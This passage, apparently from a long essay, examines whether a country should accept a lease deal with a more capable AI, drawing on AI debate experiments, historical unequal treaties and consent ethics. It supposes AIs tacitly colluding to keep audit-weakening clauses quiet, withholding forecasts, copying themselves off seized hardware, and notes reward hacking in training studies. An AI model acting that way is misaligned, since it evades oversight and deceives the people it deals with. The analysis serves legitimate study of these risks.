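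An honest debate that reaches the right verdict may still influence people in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments, and can select, order and frame true claims to serve another purpose. In the paper's model, a debater can reveal a little about an unrelated matter in every round without hurting its chance of winning, and the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater could therefore be right that the drug works while leaving officials with the impression that renewal is inevitable.

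### Does debate work in experiments?

The best evidence with human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 507 people judged obscure questions about science and technology, each with one true and one false answer. About half of them began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns each. The researchers also tested a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and used weaker AI systems as judges.

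| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, a single AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped the people and the single AI didn't, which is a good reason to prefer two opposed advisers to one. But guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so 57.6 per cent accuracy is modest. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance.

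People are also open to rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, long-windedness, faulty logic or an emphasis on first impressions. On average this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. No single trick had a statistically significant effect. The researchers had also kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

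A critic helps only if it knows more than the judge and the judge checks what it says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker AI judges assessed stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In those two pairs, the critics were no better than the judges at spotting errors, and the judges summarized the criticism instead of checking it. One critique gave most of the benefit, so a ministry might not need a long debate.

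Debate can also improve an AI during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker AI judged its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval and then got worse at mathematics. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and stayed high for longer. Training that used the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Limits on length and speed similarly removed the AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments.

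These researchers all knew the right answers, so they could tell when debate had misled the judge. A ministry considering the lease couldn't make that check, because nobody will know the right answer for years. It would have to assume that a method that works on detective stories and mathematics also works on questions about the future of its electricity grid.

### Would rival AIs expose a bad clause?

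Several AIs competing for the same lease would each have a reason to criticize the others' terms. In Filiz-Ozbay's insurance model, such competition can reveal hidden dangers. If one AI asks for yearly audits instead of continuous ones, a rival could try to win the lease by explaining the risk and offering to keep the audits continuous. The ministry would get better terms and could use what it learned in later negotiations.

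That last benefit for the ministry could deter the rival. Once officials understand what they lose with yearly audits, they will look for the same clause in every offer, including the rival's next one. If all the AIs want less supervision in the long run, they might compete on the price of the drug but not on the audits.

Rival AIs could keep quiet about the clause without lying or even communicating. Suppose two AIs split 30 a year equally as long as neither mentions it. An AI that speaks up gains 50 once, but then neither earns anything more from the clause. Silence is better for each AI if it values a gain next year at more than 70 per cent of the same gain this year. If five AIs split the 30, the threshold rises to 88 per cent. More rivals make silence harder to sustain, but AIs that are patient enough could still sustain it. If they could also inspect how the others make decisions, as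 Yudkowsky and Soares expect of superintelligences, they could trust one another to stay silent.

Rivals might also stay silent because they have all missed the same thing. If three advisers each have a 20 per cent chance of overlooking the effect on the grid, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.8 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but 20 per cent if they always make the same mistakes.

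AI systems that judge answers tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of about 0.66 to 0.97 in panels whose members all used the same model. At a correlation of 0.7, ten advisers are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged 83 cases that another model had confidently got wrong. Their median answer repeated the mistake in 82 of them. These cases were probably harder than usual, and none involved forecasting, so the figure doesn't show how often advisers would all miss the same danger in a lease. But it suggests that a ministry should not treat agreement among three companies' models as three independent opinions. Adding some human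 specialists and models with very different training would probably help more than adding another popular chatbot.

### What can advisers check now?

Advice is most useful when people can soon check it themselves. A ministry could already use AI advisers to examine what the lease promises, how much capacity it gives away and how dependent the country is becoming.

| Part of the deal | What an adviser can do now | What would settle a disagreement |
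|---|---|---|
| Stated benefit | Look for errors in the drug trial | Another trial |
| Capacity conceded | Add up the chips, money and access across all the clauses | Meters, accounts and the text of the lease |
| Dependence created | Count other suppliers, drug stocks and staff who could take over | A week in which hospitals work without the AI |
| Effects over a year or two | Make forecasts with dates and probabilities | The outcome, in time for a review |
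| Control left after ten years | Describe ways the country could lose it | Nothing before the country tries to take it back |
| Dangers that nobody has listed | Suggest more of them | Nothing, because no list is provably complete |

For the first three rows, the adviser doesn't have to be loyal. A ministry can use an adviser it doesn't trust to find a mistake in the accounts, as long as its own staff can confirm it. The adviser could still fail to report other mistakes, so the ministry would be wise to pay a second adviser for any that the first one missed.

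Officials could at least ask for early signs of whether the country will still have control after ten years. An adviser that predicts the country will be able to manage without the AI in year ten should also be able to predict how many days the hospitals could manage without it in year three. A test in year three wouldn't prove the longer forecast right, but a bad result would be a strong reason to stop believing it.

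## What happened in past agreements between unequal parties?

No country has yet made a long-term deal with a more capable AI, but weaker parties have made long agreements with stronger or better-informed ones for centuries, and historians know how some of them turned out. The best-known cases also involved armies, misleading translations or people who urgently needed money, so it takes some care to work out how much of the harm came from one side foreseeing the consequences better than the other.

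### Protection at the ally's expense

In the 1790s the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, governed Bengal and competed with several Indian states for control of the rest of India. Under a *subsidiary alliance*, it stationed troops in a ruler's territory to defend him, and he paid for them. Hyderabad signed one on 1 September 1798. Its ruler, the Nizam, agreed to dismiss the French officers in his army and accept a permanent British force, according to Telangana360's *Hyderabad Treaty of Subsidiary Alliance* (2026). *The Evolution of British Policy Towards Indian States, 1774-1858* (Panikkar, 1929) adds that the alliance could not be dissolved and that it isolated Hyderabad diplomatically.

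The Nizam had good reason to want protection, since the Marathas, a neighbouring confederacy, had defeated him three years earlier while the British stayed neutral. But he lost his own best troops when the French officers left, so the next time he needed help, only the Company could supply it. As the essay *The Marquess Wellesley K.G. in India, 1798-1805* recounts, a second treaty in October 1800 raised the British force from 6,000 men to 10,000. In return, the Nizam gave up the land he had gained from the partition of Mysore a year before and let the Company settle his disputes.

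Awadh, in northern India, had relied on the East India Company's troops since the 1760s. In an 1808 speech recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, Lord Folkestone accused the governor-general, Lord Wellesley, of breaking the Company's 1798 treaty with Awadh's ruler, the nawab. Under that treaty, the Company kept at least 10,000 men in Awadh and the nawab paid 7.6 million rupees a year. If the country's defence required more than 13,000 men, he would also pay for the extra men. He gave up foreign relations but kept "full authority" over his own troops and subjects.

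The clause about extra troops hurt the nawab because Wellesley could decide how many men the defence required. According to Folkestone, Wellesley sent more troops though there was no real danger, and the nawab had to disband his own army to pay for them. When the nawab admitted that he might one day fall behind, Wellesley demanded land as security. The treaty allowed the Company to ask for security only after a missed payment, and the nawab hadn't missed one. In November 1801 the nawab signed away more than half his territory. The land he gave up had a yearly income of 13.5 million rupees, nearly 1.8 times the original payment.

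Folkestone was speaking as a prosecutor, and the Commons rejected his charges. But he drew his facts from Wellesley's own papers, and he complained that the nawab had no way to tell his side.

Both rulers could have known a good deal about what they were agreeing to. Panikkar describes the first Awadh alliance as a way to defend the Company's territory at the nawab's expense, and the Nizam could have studied thirty years of that alliance before he signed his own. Wellesley later wrote to the Company's representative at Hyderabad that such alliances were meant to keep the allied states from combining against the British. He left this aim out of the treaties, but a ruler could have guessed it from the clause on foreign relations. The rulers signed mainly because their alternatives were worse, and each treaty made those alternatives worse still, much as in Fearon's model of territorial concessions.

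Neither state recovered what it had conceded. The Company annexed Awadh in 1856. The nizams governed Hyderabad internally until India took it over by force in 1948, but they had long been what Wilkinson (2023), in *Empire of Influence*, calls "nominally independent, but practically subordinate".

### One treaty in two languages

In February 1840 Captain William Hobson offered Māori chiefs in northern New Zealand the British Crown's protection from lawless settlers and foreign powers. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs ceded "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". But the chiefs heard and signed a Māori text, in which they gave the Queen *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, their full chiefly authority.

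The texts also differed on land. The English text gave the Crown the sole right to buy it. But Henry Williams, the missionary who translated the treaty, later recalled telling the chiefs that the Queen would only get the first offer. Within days, one signatory offered land to a settler. When he heard this was no longer allowed, he asked whether people thought he wouldn't do as he liked with his own property.

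The Waitangi Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) summarizes its finding on these signings. The Tribunal is a commission that New Zealand's parliament set up in 1975 to examine claims under the treaty. It found that Britain meant to acquire the power to make law for everyone, but that Hobson did not explain this to the chiefs. The chiefs, it said, had agreed that he would control British subjects while they went on ruling their own people as his equals. The finding covers only the first signings, in the Bay of Islands and Hokianga, and the Tribunal did not say how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it has today. The NZ Herald points out that the finding reversed earlier Tribunal reports.

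The Crown's lawyers argued that the chiefs fully understood the Treaty, since several objected in their speeches that the Governor would be above them. The Waitangi Tribunal replied in its full report, *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti The Declaration and the Treaty* (2014), that some chiefs raised this fear to hear Hobson deny it. Only a rough record of the speeches survives, so both readings depend on inference. The Tribunal's is more convincing because it explains why chiefs who demanded equality with the Governor on 5 February signed the next day.

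These chiefs had feared that soldiers would come, that settlers would swamp them and that they would lose their land, according to extracts in the Waitangi Tribunal's *Relevant findings from Wai 1040 Te Paparahi o Te Raki*. All of this happened. They had asked the right questions and trusted the missionaries' reassuring answers, but they could not know that the British government had already decided to found a settler colony.

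The Māori who signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840 had little sense of how quickly settlers would outnumber them. About 70,000 Māori and 2,000 settlers lived in New Zealand that year, but settlers were the majority by 1858 (NZHistory, *NZ in the 19th century*). From the 1870s, many settlers felt they could ignore the treaty (Te Ara, *Māori and European population numbers, 1840–1881*). By 1920, Māori owned about 8 per cent of the land (Tupu.nz, *History of Māori Land*).

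Settlements have returned some land and money, but not the shared authority. In a report on the same northern district, the Waitangi Tribunal (2025) recommended that the Crown return all the land it owns there and discuss new constitutional arrangements. The government doesn't have to follow such recommendations. In July 2026 the Tribunal found that ministers had again breached the treaty's principles, this time by approving plans to weaken or repeal treaty protections in 18 pieces of legislation, as Bailey-McDowell (2026) reports in *'Prejudice': Tribunal finds reforms breach multiple Treaty principles*.

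### Selling a share of Russian industry

In October 1992 the Russian government began giving each of about 150 million citizens a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. They could exchange it for shares in state enterprises, put it in an investment fund or sell it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Quiet Start for Russia's Privatization* reported that the government had set aside 35 per cent of the enterprises' shares for voucher holders. About 30 per cent of Russians sold their vouchers for cash, and an estimated 46 per cent invested them, according to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization*.

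People who sold their vouchers got very little. In early November 1992 a voucher traded at just over 4,000 roubles, or about $10, so all 150 million would have cost roughly $1.5 billion. Some people got even less. *Yeltsin's 'people's capitalism' scheme aids mafia* (Clarke, 1992) describes a handwritten notice outside a Moscow bread shop offering 1,000 roubles per voucher. Anyone who accepted lost three-quarters of the market price because they didn't know the day's price, which they could have found in a newspaper.

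People who sold at the full market price had a harder decision. Vouchers nearly reached 50,000 roubles in March 1994. Most of that rise was inflation, but the price in dollars had still roughly tripled. A pensioner whose savings had lost almost all their value might still reasonably have sold earlier. Many who invested did no better, because they chose unlicensed funds whose directors disappeared with the money. Factory managers knew best which enterprises were worth owning, and insiders ended up controlling most of them.

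Russians who sold their vouchers had no right to buy them back, and the vouchers expired in mid-1994. But the Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked* credits the programme with creating a securities market and selling 12,000 enterprises, and Boycko, in *Voucher privatization*, argues that a politically feasible programme can also be good for efficiency. A few businessmen acquired some of the largest oil and metals companies through separate auctions in 1995, so the vouchers are not responsible for everything that followed.

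### Oil that nobody had found yet

In 1901 the Shah of Persia granted William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor, a sixty-year right to look for oil in most of the country. Persia got £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16 per cent of the yearly net profits. D'Arcy nearly ran out of money before his drillers struck oil in 1908.

When the Shah granted D'Arcy the concession, neither man knew whether there was enough oil to sell. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals, such as insurance, can benefit both parties only while they share uncertainty. The concession was partly like this, because the Shah got a small certain payment while D'Arcy took most of the risk.

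The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which took over the concession, could later foresee more than Persia could, because it knew its own reserves, costs and plans. It also calculated the profits of which Persia was due 16 per cent. Its payment to Persia fell from about £1.3 million for 1930 to about £300,000 for 1931. Reza Shah, who by then ruled the country, cancelled the concession in 1932.

The Anglo-Persian Oil Company and the Shah signed a new oil concession in 1933. It guaranteed Persia minimum payments and reduced the company's area to about a fifth of the original. But the old concession would have expired in 1961, and the new one was to run until 1993. The Shah had therefore accepted 32 more years of foreign control in exchange for better terms in the present, and those extra years were much harder to value than a minimum payment. The finance minister who signed for Persia later told parliament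 that he had had no choice.

In 1951 the country, by then called Iran, nationalized its oil. The company withdrew its British staff and threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and exports almost stopped. In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped organize a coup against the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. The following year, a group of foreign companies took over production and agreed to split the profits equally with Iran. From then on Iran formally owned the oilfields, but it did not run them until 1973.

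### When does a host country regain control?

The economist Raymond Vernon called this kind of shift an *obsolescing bargain* in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Suppose an oil company must spend £10 million on drilling, with a one in ten chance of finding oil worth £200 million after running costs. It needs half of the oil's value to break even on average, so a government that wants it to drill has to offer at least that much. Once the company has found oil, the £10 million is spent and it can't take the wells with it, so it would rather stay for a tenth of the value than leave with nothing. If local engineers have also learned to run the wells, the government can demand far better terms or do without the company.

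Iran met only one of these conditions in 1951. The refinery at Abadan, the largest in the world, could not be moved out of the country. But foreign companies still controlled most of the tankers and access to most customers, so Iran could sell hardly any of its oil. Vernon's argument fits the 1970s better, when oil-exporting countries with more experience and more buyers took over one concession after another.

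For an AI, the first condition would hold only for the hardware. A country could seize the data centre and its chips, but the AI could have copied itself elsewhere over its network connection within hours. An oil investor's most valuable asset is stuck in the host country, whereas the most valuable asset in the lease is the AI itself, which can leave. The building can't be moved, but the country already owned it.

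The second condition could hold for the cure. Once local chemists could make the drug, the country would no longer need the AI to make it and could offer much less to renew the deal. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to ask for its concessions in advance or to keep the manufacturing method secret. The country's understanding of AI would also grow over ten years, but the AI would be improving too. Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987) found that manufacturing investors, unlike mining and oil companies, did not steadily lose their bargaining power. Companies that keep bringing in new technology stay useful, and so could an AI that produced a new cure every few years.

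### The deals that nobody investigates

These cases are famous partly because they ended badly. Governments do not set up tribunals to examine concessions that enriched both sides, so a list of well-known unequal agreements makes such agreements look worse than they usually are.

Botswana did well from its partnership with De Beers, despite starting as the weaker party. When it became independent in 1966, Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world and had very few university graduates. De Beers found diamonds there the next year. The company knew far more about mining than the government did, and it controlled most of the world's diamond trade. The government began with a 15 per cent share of the mining company and raised it to 50 per cent in the 1970s. Counting taxes and royalties, the government has since received most of the profits, and it spent much of the money on roads,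 schools and clinics. Botswana's economy was among the fastest-growing in the world for about three decades.

The diamonds could not be moved, and De Beers needed Botswana's cooperation because a large producer selling independently could have brought down the world price. The government also hired outside experts and revisited the terms repeatedly as it learned more. Both of Vernon's conditions therefore largely held. Even this deal had a long-run downside, because Botswana came to depend on diamonds for most of its exports, and its economy shrank in 2024 when demand fell. De Beers suffered from the same fall, so it doesn't seem to have foreseen the danger and kept quiet about it.

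### Was unequal foresight to blame?

One way to separate unequal foresight from the other causes is to ask what the weaker side would have done if it had known everything the stronger side knew. The answers are guesses, but they differ widely between the cases.

| Agreement | Other pressures | What better information would probably have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad, 1798 | Fear of the Marathas | The terms, perhaps, but not the need for an ally |
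| Awadh, 1801 | British troops already in the country | Almost nothing |
| Waitangi, 1840 | Disorder among settlers, and British silence about sovereignty | Many chiefs would probably have refused |
| Russian vouchers, 1992–1994 | Poverty, inflation and fraudulent funds | Some people would have kept their vouchers or chosen better shares |
| Persia, 1901 | The Shah's need for cash | Little, because D'Arcy didn't know either |
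| Persia, 1933 | Falling oil income and the threat of a long dispute | The extension to 1993 |

The outcome in Awadh was almost entirely the result of force. Unequal information mattered most at Waitangi, where the chiefs did not know Britain's intentions. Hobson could have told them in one sentence, and an honest AI would have to answer a direct question about its own intentions. The 1933 extension is closer to the problem with the lease, because the Shah could read the new date but had no good way to judge what the extra years would be worth.

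None of these agreements met all four conditions: honesty, free choice, full performance, and consequences that only one side could foresee. They therefore can't show how often such deals go wrong. They are better evidence about what happens once a weaker party has become dependent, because the Nizam needed British troops and Iran needed foreign tankers regardless of how the dependence began.

People within the stronger parties also disagreed with each other. Folkestone attacked Wellesley in the British parliament, and the descendants of settlers voted to create the Waitangi Tribunal. People who had lost control could look for allies on the other side, which might be impossible if that side were thousands of copies of one AI. But copies with the same goals might be more reliable than a company that kept changing its leaders. The nawab's treaty was about four months old when Wellesley arrived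 in India and, by Folkestone's account, began planning to get around it.

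## Does consent make such a deal legitimate?

According to the Waitangi Tribunal, the chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi in February 1840 had not agreed to give up their sovereignty, because nobody had explained that part to them. The country that leases out its data centre, by contrast, reads the actual terms in its own language and signs freely. If it has lost control of its affairs by year ten, the AI can still point to its signed consent. Philosophers and courts disagree about how far such consent makes a deal legitimate.

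### Do fair steps lead to a fair result?

Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argues that a distribution of goods is just, however unequal, if free exchange between consenting adults produced it from a just starting point. In his example, a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000. Nozick argues that nobody has grounds to complain if everyone's holdings were fair before and everyone paid gladly, and that people who stayed at home still have what they had.

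The lease seems to pass this test. The country owned the data centre, the AI found the cure, and neither used force or fraud. The book concludes that a researcher who invents a drug and sells it only on his own terms wrongs nobody, because other people are no worse off than they would have been without it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that unjust results can also come from ignorance. In an example from *Just Transfer* (2005), someone sells a diamond cheaply because both sides think it is glass. Nobody cheats, yet few people would call it fully just for the buyer to keep the diamond after discovering its value. A defender of the principle could say that a step is just only if it is free of error, but error is so common that the principle would then justify very little. The lease is harder to defend than the diamond sale because the AI knows what it is buying.

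Cohen also argued that a transfer can change outsiders' shares. *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005) explains that what people can do with their money depends partly on how much others have. Fans who want to see a game may not want to give someone power over them. Each might stay away if enough others did, and Cohen suggested that they could vote for a tax to limit differences in wealth.

People can vote for such a remedy only if they see the problem. Suppose a million households each sell an AI access to their accounts for $100, and each sale costs every household 0.02 cents through some loss of shared control. Each household gains almost $100 by selling, but the million sales together cost it $200, so every household ends up $100 worse off. Households that knew this could vote to limit the sales. If the AI alone can add up the effects, nobody will propose a vote.

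Nozick's theory does limit what owners may do with their property. Nobody may buy up all the drinkable water, and the owner of the last working well in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. An AI that controlled a country's whole supply of an essential drug might be in a similar position by year eight. But the limit seems to rely on something like the no-interaction baseline, so it would protect the country only if the deal had left it worse off than it would have been without any dealings with the AI.

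### What does informed consent require?

In medicine, consent usually counts as informed when a competent patient receives full disclosure, understands it and agrees voluntarily, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*.

Many patients don't understand what they have agreed to. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), cite a study of American cancer patients in clinical trials. Of these, 29 per cent wrongly believed researchers had already proven the treatment to be the best for their cancer, and another 40 per cent were unsure. Almost two-thirds did not realize taking part carried extra risks. Dougherty (2020), quoted by the University at Buffalo, warns that requiring understanding could rule out valuable treatment and research.

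Millum and Bromwich argue that disclosure and understanding serve different purposes. Disclosure prevents one person from controlling another's decision by choosing what the other knows. The person consenting has to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are agreeing to.

They imagine two trials of a drug with a dangerous side effect. In both, the participant hears about some other risks and learns that there may be unknown ones. The consent is valid if the researcher doesn't know about the side effect either, but invalid if she knows and says nothing, even though the participant understands the same things in both trials. By this standard, the Shah's ignorance about Persian oil in 1901 did not invalidate his consent, because D'Arcy was equally ignorant.

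Good intentions don't excuse withholding information from people whose consent is needed. In a 1963 case discussed by Bromwich and Millum (2013), researchers at a Brooklyn hospital injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. The researchers said they had wanted to avoid frightening people. An AI would make the same mistake if it withheld information from ministry officials to spare them needless worry.

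Millum and Bromwich require the party asking for consent to disclose whatever it knows, has reason to think relevant, and judges that the other side would reasonably expect to hear. Like a surgeon's duty to warn patients without being asked, this would help people who are unaware of a risk.

### Everything disclosed and nothing understood

Suppose the AI hands over all its forecasts, in 40,000 pages that nobody at the ministry can follow. The disclosure is complete and nobody has pressured the officials, but their consent still fails the usual medical standard because they do not understand what they have read.

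Millum and Bromwich would also question the disclosure. A researcher who explains risks in English to someone who speaks only Spanish controls what that person learns just as much as if she had said nothing, and technical jargon can have the same effect. An AI may be unable to explain its reasoning but still able to state its conclusion, for example that by year eight the country will probably be unable to run its hospitals without the AI. The officials couldn't check this forecast, but they would know what they were being asked to risk. If the AI could have stated the forecast plainly but supplied only the 40,000 pages, it would have hidden the forecast from them.

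Some consequences may be impossible to summarize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of experiences that change people's values so deeply that nobody can know beforehand what they will be like. Some philosophers think that patients can still give valid consent in such cases if they know how little they understand. This view would apply to a ministry that knew it couldn't evaluate the forecasts, but not to one that thought it was signing an ordinary lease.

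On Millum and Bromwich's account, the answer also depends on whether the loss of control is a risk of the deal or part of it. People can consent to an operation without understanding its risks, but not without understanding which rights they are giving up. The written terms of the lease cover the use of a building for ten years, not who will run the hospitals, so the loss of control looks like a risk. But if the AI is almost certain that the loss will happen, calling it a risk is misleading, just as it would be misleading for a surgeon to list blindness as a possible complication when sure that the operation will blind the patient.

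### Isn't this true of surgery too?

Patients accept operations they don't understand, and almost nobody thinks this makes surgery illegitimate. One difference is that hospitals have records of how earlier patients fared, while no such records exist for leases to a more capable AI.

Patients also keep the power to decide what happens next. People in a clinical trial can withdraw at any time, so they can stop when it starts to go badly even if they misunderstood it at the beginning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may be unable to waive this right because waiving it would put them under someone else's arbitrary control. Some operations are irreversible, but a patient who has given up one kidney can still refuse to give up the other. A country that had lost control might be unable to refuse the AI's next request.

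### When a deal helps both sides but is still unfair

A person can understand a deal perfectly and still get unfair terms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if she had died of thirst, but worse off than if she had paid a fair price. Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), argued that a deal can benefit both sides and still take unfair advantage of one of them. He judged a price fair if it was roughly what the buyer would have paid in a competitive market.

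The ten-year lease in the earlier example of hidden options could be exploitative in this sense. The country got only 10 of the total gain of 90. Under the five-year lease that the AI never showed it, the country would have gained 35 and the AI 45.

Matt Zwolinski defends many such exchanges in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008). After a hurricane, people get angry at a merchant who sells generators at high prices but not at someone who brought none, although the merchant has helped more. High prices also encourage others to bring supplies. By the same reasoning, an AI that sells a cure at a very high price treats people no worse than one that keeps the cure to itself.

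Zwolinski's argument is strong when the buyer gains from the deal, but the country cannot tell whether it will gain. If the control it gives up turns out to be worth more than the cure, the deal has harmed the country, and the comparison with the merchant no longer applies. Wertheimer also separated whether a deal is wrong from whether outsiders should stop it. Someone could think the AI was asking far too much and still believe the country should be free to accept.

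### Things that people may not sell

John Stuart Mill usually opposed interfering with choices that affect only the person who makes them, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. He argued that we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and that a person who becomes a slave gives up all future use of that freedom. But Nozick thought a free system would allow such contracts.

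A country that signs the lease gives up far less than a slave does, so another of Mill's arguments fits it better. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he wrote that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but not when they decide irrevocably today what will suit them in the distant future. They have not yet experienced the result, and they can't change their minds once they have. This is a reason to trust the ministry's judgement less the longer the lease lasts and the harder it is to undo.

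In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways the law protects what people have. Under a *property rule*, others can get something only at a price its owner accepts, as when someone buys a house. Under a *liability rule*, others can take it at a price an outside body sets, as when the state takes a house to build a road. Under an *inalienability rule*, the owner may not sell it at all, as with votes in most democracies.

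Inalienability rules can protect people other than the seller. Calabresi and Melamed describe a landowner who wants to sell to a polluter, whose neighbours might together be willing to pay more to prevent the sale, but there are too many of them to organize. People can also use such rules to protect themselves from a future temptation, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Before any AI makes an offer, a country could pass a law that lets it lease out buildings but forbids it to sell its right to audit them.

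### What would a court do?

Courts rarely release people from a contract just because they made a bad bargain. In occupied Greece in 1942, a woman borrowed 500,000 drachmas, worth perhaps $25, and promised to repay $2,000 with interest. A Texas court enforced the agreement in 1949.

Courts sometimes undo a sale because of a mistake about a basic fact. In 1887 a Michigan court allowed a seller to keep a cow that both sides had thought was barren, because she was pregnant and worth about ten times the price. But two years earlier, a Wisconsin court refused to help a woman who had sold a stone for $1 and later learned it was a diamond worth about $700. American courts also tend to refuse relief to people who knew their knowledge was limited and went ahead anyway. A ministry that recorded its doubts might therefore have a weaker claim than one that never thought of the danger.

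The doctrine of mistake covers facts that already exist when the parties sign. The doctrines of impossibility and frustration apply when later events make a contract impossible to perform or defeat its purpose. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, notes that the line between present and future is unclear, so courts have treated nearly identical cases under different rules. Dependence would appear in year eight, but the country's lawyers could argue that the AI knew in year one that the lease would cause it.

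Courts can also refuse to enforce *unconscionable* terms, usually ones that unreasonably favour one side when the other had no meaningful choice. In a 1965 case, a furniture shop in Washington sold goods on credit under a contract that let it repossess everything a customer had bought over several years if she missed a payment on the latest item. The appeals court told the lower court to consider whether this was unconscionable. Judges look at whether terms were unfair when the parties signed. They seldom strike down terms for organizations that had their own lawyers, so a state would probably have to rely on exit clauses it had negotiated.

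### The case for letting people decide

Anyone who wants to forbid the lease has to explain why their judgement should replace the country's. A doctor who overrules a patient at least claims to know more about medicine, but an outsider who objects to the lease can't predict the next twenty years any better than the ministry can.

The people with the most at stake may also know something the objector doesn't. Someone with early Alzheimer's disease might give up a lot of political control for ten more years of recognizing their children. That choice isn't a mistake just because a healthy person might choose differently.

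People who claim to protect others from bad bargains may also profit from doing so. Britain justified the Crown's sole right to buy Māori land partly as protection against speculators. With only one legal buyer, Māori often had to accept low prices, and the Crown resold land for much more. A government that gave itself the sole right to deal with AI systems could make similar profits at its citizens' expense.

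Courts also have a good reason to enforce bad bargains, because the weaker side too benefits from being able to make binding promises. If a country could cancel any contract it came to regret, an AI would be less willing to deliver the cure in return for ten years' use of a building.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that doctors generally may not force treatment on a competent patient, even if the refusal rests on a simple misunderstanding. By that reasoning, a country may refuse the lease without understanding it. But the ministry's refusal also denies the cure to patients who would have accepted, so an anti-paternalist might object to the refusal as well as to a ban.

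These arguments are convincing when a deal binds only the people who make it. A user who knows they don't fully understand the risks should usually still be free to let an assistant read their mail. But Mill's principle gives people authority only over their own bodies and minds. The lease would also affect people who never agreed to it, so protecting them is not paternalism.

### Who could sign for everyone else?

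Adding fluoride to drinking water is a better medical comparison for the lease than surgery is. A patient who consents to surgery gives up only their own rights, but fluoride affects everyone who drinks the water, without each person's consent. If the decision to add it is legitimate, it is because residents elected the council that made it and can elect another to reverse it.

An elected government can lease out a building on the same basis, but it is much less clear that it can agree to something that would leave the next government unable to decide. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature can't transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people only delegated it. So although a vote in parliament would give the lease more authority than a minister's signature, it might still not authorize a permanent loss of control.

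No one has a general right to make agreements on humanity's behalf, but the International Seabed Authority can do so for a limited purpose. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, it acts for humanity as a whole when it makes contracts to explore for minerals on the deep seabed. Governments began negotiating the convention in 1973, and it took effect in 1994, but the United States never ratified it. An AI would have little reason to wait that long for humanity's consent if a single country could give it what it wanted.

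People who are not yet born can't consent to a transfer, and Cohen pointed out that they too may have an interest in stopping it. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that one generation has no right to bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and proposed that laws and public debts expire after that. James Madison replied that some debts pay for things later generations also enjoy, so it is fair for them to share the cost.

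The cure fits Madison's argument, since it would also benefit people born after the deal. Doctors treat unconscious patients under *presumed consent*, because most people would agree if asked, and a ministry could reasonably presume that later generations would want a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It would be much harder to presume that they would want to lose the power to change the arrangement. Jefferson's limit would allow a ten-year lease, but not a loss of control that people still couldn't reverse in year twenty.

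## What does refusing cost, and when is accepting right?

Later generations might regret the lease, but the people who would lose most from refusing it are alive now, and many of them would die before a better offer came. A ministry that turns down the cure should have some idea of how many people would die waiting.

### How many people would a refusal harm?

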